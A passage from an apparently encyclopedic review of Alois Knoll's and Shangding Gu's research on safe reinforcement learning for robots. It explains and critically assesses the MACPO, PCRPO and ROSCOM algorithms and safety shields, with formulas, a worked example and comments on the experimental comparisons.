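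Knoll said he would be comfortable in a driverless car if he could be sure the technology worked, a condition that is also missing on Robohub. He saw no reason to trust such a car less than an autonomous aeroplane, since the only basic difference was that a car's environment is much more complicated. That is a large difference, and Gu, Knoll and their co-authors later found that safe reinforcement learning could not deal with it.

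He also asked whether the person who programmed a car's computer is responsible for what the car does. He gave no answer, but warned that failing to find a satisfactory one would be "a major obstacle" to selling the cars. The review includes a similar question about robots in general.

An earlier interview with Knoll appeared in the newsletter of SafeTRANS, a German network for safety-critical electronics in transport that his institute, fortiss, had just joined. The issue, *Innovation mit vereinten Kräften* (2014), was mainly about a new EU funding programme for electronics, as were most of Knoll's answers. He wanted Europe to lead in designing and producing cyber-physical systems and feared that it would otherwise become a technological backwater. He recalled that Europe had created the GSM standard for mobile phones but had still lost its place in that industry.

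Near the end he described autonomous systems as the most complex machines people had ever conceived and built, and said they would challenge every discipline, including ethics and law. He wanted research institutes to develop technical standards by testing which designs make sense, not by sitting on committees. Companies would then adopt those standards together, since no European firm was still big enough to set them for a whole industry. Eight years later, he and his co-authors still knew of no such standard for reinforcement learning.

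Knoll has also given two interviews on AI and robotics in the Human Brain Project to the German journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*, published as Visser's *KI und Robotik für das Human Brain Project* (2014) and *AI and Robotics for the Human Brain Project II* (2018).

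## Safe learning algorithms developed with Shangding Gu

Shangding Gu, the first author of the review, wrote his doctoral thesis at Knoll's chair. He submitted *Safe Reinforcement Learning to Make Decisions in Robotics* (2024) in December 2023 and took the oral examination in September 2024. Knoll supervised the thesis and was one of its two examiners, alongside Jun Wang, probably the Jun Wang of University College London who co-wrote one of Gu's first papers on safe learning.

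On his TUM page, Shangding Gu calls himself a guest researcher at the chair. He interned at Microsoft from April to August 2023 and started a monthly online seminar on safe reinforcement learning. His interests now include language models and chip manufacturing. The computer science bibliography dblp lists several benchmarks he worked on in 2025, including one that tests how well AI models understand vehicle accidents. In 2024, he, Knoll and Ming Jin published a method that uses reinforcement learning to write better training instructions for language models.

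Knoll co-authored all three algorithms described below, but other groups contributed important parts. Jakub Grudzien Kuba, then at Oxford, shared first authorship of the earliest one and had already developed its turn-taking method for learners without safety limits. Knoll and Ming Jin of Virginia Tech advised equally on the second, which also has two Microsoft co-authors. The third extends a method from Jan Peters's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Guang Chen of Tongji University in Shanghai was its corresponding author, and Chinese sources and the state of Hesse, where Darmstadt is, funded the work.

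### Learning in turns

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) explain why machines that share a space can't each learn safety alone. For example, either of two cars at a junction can cross safely if the other waits, but not if both cross at once. The paper's algorithm, MACPO, extends the constrained Markov decision process to a team. The learners share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. One learner's action can also raise another's costs later, as when a car runs a red light and the resulting traffic jam endangers other people.

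If all the learners change their policies at once, each adapts to what the others used to do, like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction. MACPO has them take turns, in a new random order each round. The second learner takes the first one's new policy into account, the third takes account of both, and so on. For two learners, the mathematics behind this is

A(a₁, a₂) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂)

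A is the *advantage*, the extra reward that the actions a₁ and a₂ are expected to earn compared with the team's present behaviour. A₁ is the first learner's share, and A₂ is what the second adds once a₁ is known. If each learner finds a change that makes its own term positive, the total is positive too.

Safety needs another formula, which each learner applies to its own costs:

new cost ≤ old cost + L + ν(D₁ + D₂ + …)

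L is the estimated effect of the learner's own new policy. Each D measures how far one learner has changed its policy, in the situation where the change is largest. The constant ν is large enough to cover whatever the estimate leaves out, including the effects of the other learners' changes. A learner may choose only a policy that keeps the right-hand side within its limit, and earlier learners' changes leave less room under that limit.

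If the learners follow this procedure exactly, the team's reward never falls from one round to the next and every policy meets its limits. The limits apply to average cost, so a single run can still exceed them. The guarantee holds from the beginning only if the first policy is safe, and in the experiments the learners started with unsafe policies.

The procedure is too cautious to use as it stands. The constant is

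ν = 4γM / (1 − γ)²

where M is the largest amount by which any single action can change the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. A learner whose expected cost is 1 below its limit would then need the D's to add up to less than about 0.000025, which allows only minute changes. Computing the largest change over every possible situation is also impractical.

The working version of MACPO therefore limits the average change instead of the largest one, and it treats changes in reward and cost as linear. This can produce a policy that breaks a limit, in which case the program takes a step that only reduces cost. *SafeDiSTL*, a 2026 paper on safe learning for teams, explains in its appendix that because of these approximations and the limited data, MACPO with neural networks doesn't guarantee that every run stays within its limits.

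Gu and colleagues also proposed a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for unsafe behavior. It needs less computing time on most of the difficult tasks, according to their review, but gives no hard guarantee of safety.

They tested both algorithms in simulation. In most tasks, different learners controlled different parts of a single robot, such as a four-legged "ant", which had to move forward without hitting marked danger areas. In another task, two arms had to put a peg in a hole. Both algorithms reduced safety costs to zero or nearly zero, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO often exceeded the limits. This comparison is a weak test because none of those three algorithms takes safety into account.

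The comparison of rewards is more informative because it shows how much the safety limits reduced reward. HAPPO earned at least as much as the safe algorithms on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, the version without safety limits. Gu and colleagues published these results as learning curves from five runs each, without a table of final scores, and left tests on physical robots for future work.

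Knoll then co-authored two more papers with Gu. *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023) developed the work into a journal article. *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addressed the control of real robots.

### When reward and safety conflict

A neural network's *gradient* is the direction in which to change its settings so that some quantity rises fastest. A safe learner has one gradient for raising reward and another for reducing cost, and they can point in nearly opposite directions. To handle this conflict, a simple algorithm called CRPO improves reward until the cost exceeds its limit, then only reduces cost until the policy is back within the limit. Near the limit, it can keep switching between the two, with each step partly undoing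 the last.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed PCRPO, a method for combining the direction that increases reward with the direction that improves safety. In a network with only two settings, the reward direction might be (1, 0) and the safety direction (−1, 1). Raising the first setting then earns more reward, while lowering it and raising the second makes the robot safer. A step towards more reward therefore makes the robot less safe.

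PCRPO removes from each direction the part that works against the other:

reward direction: (1, 0) − (−1/2)(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

safety direction: (−1, 1) − (−1)(1, 0) = (0, 1)

The first result is perpendicular to the original safety direction, so a small step along it leaves the cost about the same. A small step along the second leaves the reward about the same. PCRPO then averages the two results to get (0.25, 0.75). The table shows the effect of a small step in each direction, in arbitrary units.

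| Update | Direction | Gain in reward | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Safety only | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Plain average | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjust the safety direction only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| PCRPO | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

PCRPO is the only one of these updates that improves both. The fourth row is based on an earlier method, gradient surgery. Gu and colleagues also tried that method on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, and PCRPO did better on both reward and cost. If the two original directions don't conflict, PCRPO averages them. If they are exactly opposite, the adjustment leaves nothing of either, and the policy stays as it is.

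The program combines the directions only when the cost is near the limit. For a simulated walking robot, the limit was 40, with a band of 5 on either side. When the cost was above 45, the program worked only on lowering it. Below 35, it worked only on raising the reward, and in between it worked on both. With a fixed band, the cost may stay slightly over the limit. In one test with a fixed band of 20 on either side, the cost settled at the edge of the band. When the band shrank during training, the cost settled at the limit.

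Gu and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, the sum of reward and safety performance rises at every update. This doesn't guarantee that the cost stays under its limit during training.

They built a set of simulated tasks called Safety-MuJoCo to compare PCRPO with CRPO, and used an existing collection, Omnisafe, to compare it with three other safe algorithms, PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian. In the Omnisafe tasks, a robot earned reward for moving fast but incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. On the one-legged "hopper", PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed safe. On the ant, it again stayed safe and earned about as much reward as the best of the others, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian went over the limit.

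These are good results against serious competitors, but they provide little evidence about safety around people. In the walking task, "cost" measures how hard the motors work, so a low cost mostly means that the robot saves energy. Training for the walking and standing-up tasks also left out safety for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could break itself or injure someone during those steps.

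Gu and colleagues used no physical robot and again published curves rather than final scores. In an extra comparison, they gave all the algorithms PCRPO's learning rate, which was more than three times the rate chosen for CUP and PPO-Lagrangian. This test therefore favoured PCRPO, whose lead over the other two grew.

Gu, Knoll and five colleagues extended this approach in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024). Their algorithm, ESPO, decides how much data to collect based on how much the two gradients conflict. It spent 99.4% of its steps improving reward inside the safe region, compared with 35.6% for CRPO. *Safe and Balanced* (2024), by the same team as PCRPO, covers tasks with several goals as well as safety limits, and appeared in a journal in 2025. Another 2025 paper, by Gu and others without Knoll, covers balancing reward and safety when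 a program learns only from recorded data.

### Margins for noisy sensors

MACPO and PCRPO let a robot try any action and measure any safety violations afterwards. Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, with a method called ATACOM. For example, if a robot arm playing air hockey has to keep its hand on the table, ATACOM offers the learning program only movements along the surface. The program can then explore freely because it can't choose unsafe movements.

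The set of safe positions is called the *constraint manifold*. For the air-hockey robot it is a flat surface, but for an arm with many joints it can be a complicated shape that the software has to follow. Some limits are one-sided, such as staying above a certain height. If g(q) ≤ 0 means that position q is safe, ATACOM adds a variable z and requires

g(q) + ½z² = 0

A square is never negative, so g(q) can't be positive. The one-sided limit has become a surface that the robot can move along.

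This depends on knowing where the table is. If a sensor puts it a few millimetres too low, the robot may hit it while following the rules perfectly. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ROSCOM*, added a safety margin to ATACOM for this reason. They assume that the errors follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. To stay safe with probability η, the robot needs a margin of

m + Φ⁻¹(η)σ

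where Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations that covers a share η of the errors. If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 mm, 99% safety requires a margin of about 4.7 mm. ROSCOM also calculates a stricter margin from conditional value at risk, here the average of the worst 1% of errors, or about 5.3 mm. Where the robot has to stay exactly on a line, errors in either direction count, and the program calculates a margin for each side.

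The probability applies to a single step, and an air-hockey run in the experiments could last 3,000 steps. If a robot stayed right at the first margin and the errors at each step were independent, it would cross the true limit about 30 times in such a run. A higher η reduces that number, but no finite margin brings it to zero. The formula also depends on the errors following a bell curve, and a faulty sensor can produce large errors far more often than a bell curve predicts.

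In simulated air hockey, ROSCOM had 50% lower costs than ATACOM and earned more reward. The reduction in cost was small in absolute terms, because both methods had very low costs and the chart comparing them runs only from 0.0015 to 0.005. ROSCOM also did better on both measures in a task where a robot had to follow a circle. It isn't clear how hard that task was, because Gu and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another.

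They report a 99% improvement in safety over two standard algorithms, CPO and PCPO, but the comparison favors ROSCOM. It receives a formula for the safety limits in advance, while CPO and PCPO have to discover the limits by violating them. In the main comparison, CPO and PCPO also had a cost limit of 25, so they had no reason to bring their costs close to zero. These differences don't explain ROSCOM's lead in reward as easily. In air hockey, CPO and PCPO never got above about 3 points, while ROSCOM's scores were many times higher.

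Gu and colleagues left experiments on real robots for future work. The Darmstadt group has since used the original method on a physical air-hockey robot (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*).

ATACOM can also take a series of safe steps that leads to a state with no safe step left, a weakness that ROSCOM's margin doesn't remove. In *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, Liu compares ATACOM to an animal that avoids each predator in turn but lets the pack surround it. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2025), without Gu or Knoll, worked on both this problem and uncertainty in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

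Gu and Knoll also worked on uncertainty about physical values such as friction and weight. Engineers often train a robot in many versions of a simulator, each with different values, so that its policy will work whatever the real ones are. The policy tends to be reliable but inefficient, and engineers usually freeze it once the robot is in use because further learning could be dangerous. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined safe reinforcement learning with methods to limit forgetting of earlier learning, so that a real robot could keep adapting safely after training.

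### Shields and provably safe methods

A *shield* is a program that sits between a policy and the motors. Before each action, it uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to check whether the action could lead to a forbidden situation, such as a collision. If so, it substitutes a safe action. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), a classical shield ensures that a robot that starts in a safe state never reaches a forbidden one, and it never interferes with a policy that is already completely safe.

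This guarantee is much stronger than those of MACPO and PCRPO, and it holds from the first step of training. However, it depends on a model, and if the model leaves out a person who can walk into the corridor, the guarantee doesn't cover that person. MACPO and PCRPO need no such model, which makes them easier to use where one isn't available, but robots trained with them learn about collisions by colliding. ROSCOM falls between the two approaches because it needs a formula for the limits and an estimate of the sensor errors.

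Matthias Althoff's group, also at the Technical University of Munich, works on provably safe methods for robots and vehicles. One of its techniques calculates all the states a machine could reach, given bounds on disturbances, and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Here too, the proof depends on how accurate the model and the assumed bounds are. A margin based on bounded errors can rule out a collision completely, which ROSCOM's bell curve can't do. But the bounds have to cover the worst case, and wider bounds leave the robot less room to move.

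Classical shields can also be too restrictive. They block any action with even a tiny chance of harm, which in an unpredictable environment may be nearly every action. A shield could allow a small risk instead, but this is hard to do one action at a time. One popular type of shield blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues show that several permitted actions can together exceed the total risk allowed.

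They also proved that no shield can fully solve this problem. For example, a coin toss might send a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that always causes an accident, when the permitted accident risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the dangerous action in only one room meets the limit, but one that chooses it in both always has an accident. Because the shield has information only about the room the robot is in, it has to block the dangerous action in at least one room. It will then interfere with a policy that chooses the dangerous action only in that room, even though that policy is within the limit. MACPO and PCRPO don't have this difficulty because they evaluate a policy by its average over many runs, which covers both rooms.

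An engineer can combine the two approaches, since Heck and colleagues' shields work with any policy. An algorithm such as PCRPO could limit harm that builds up gradually, such as motor wear, while a shield blocks the few actions that must never be taken.
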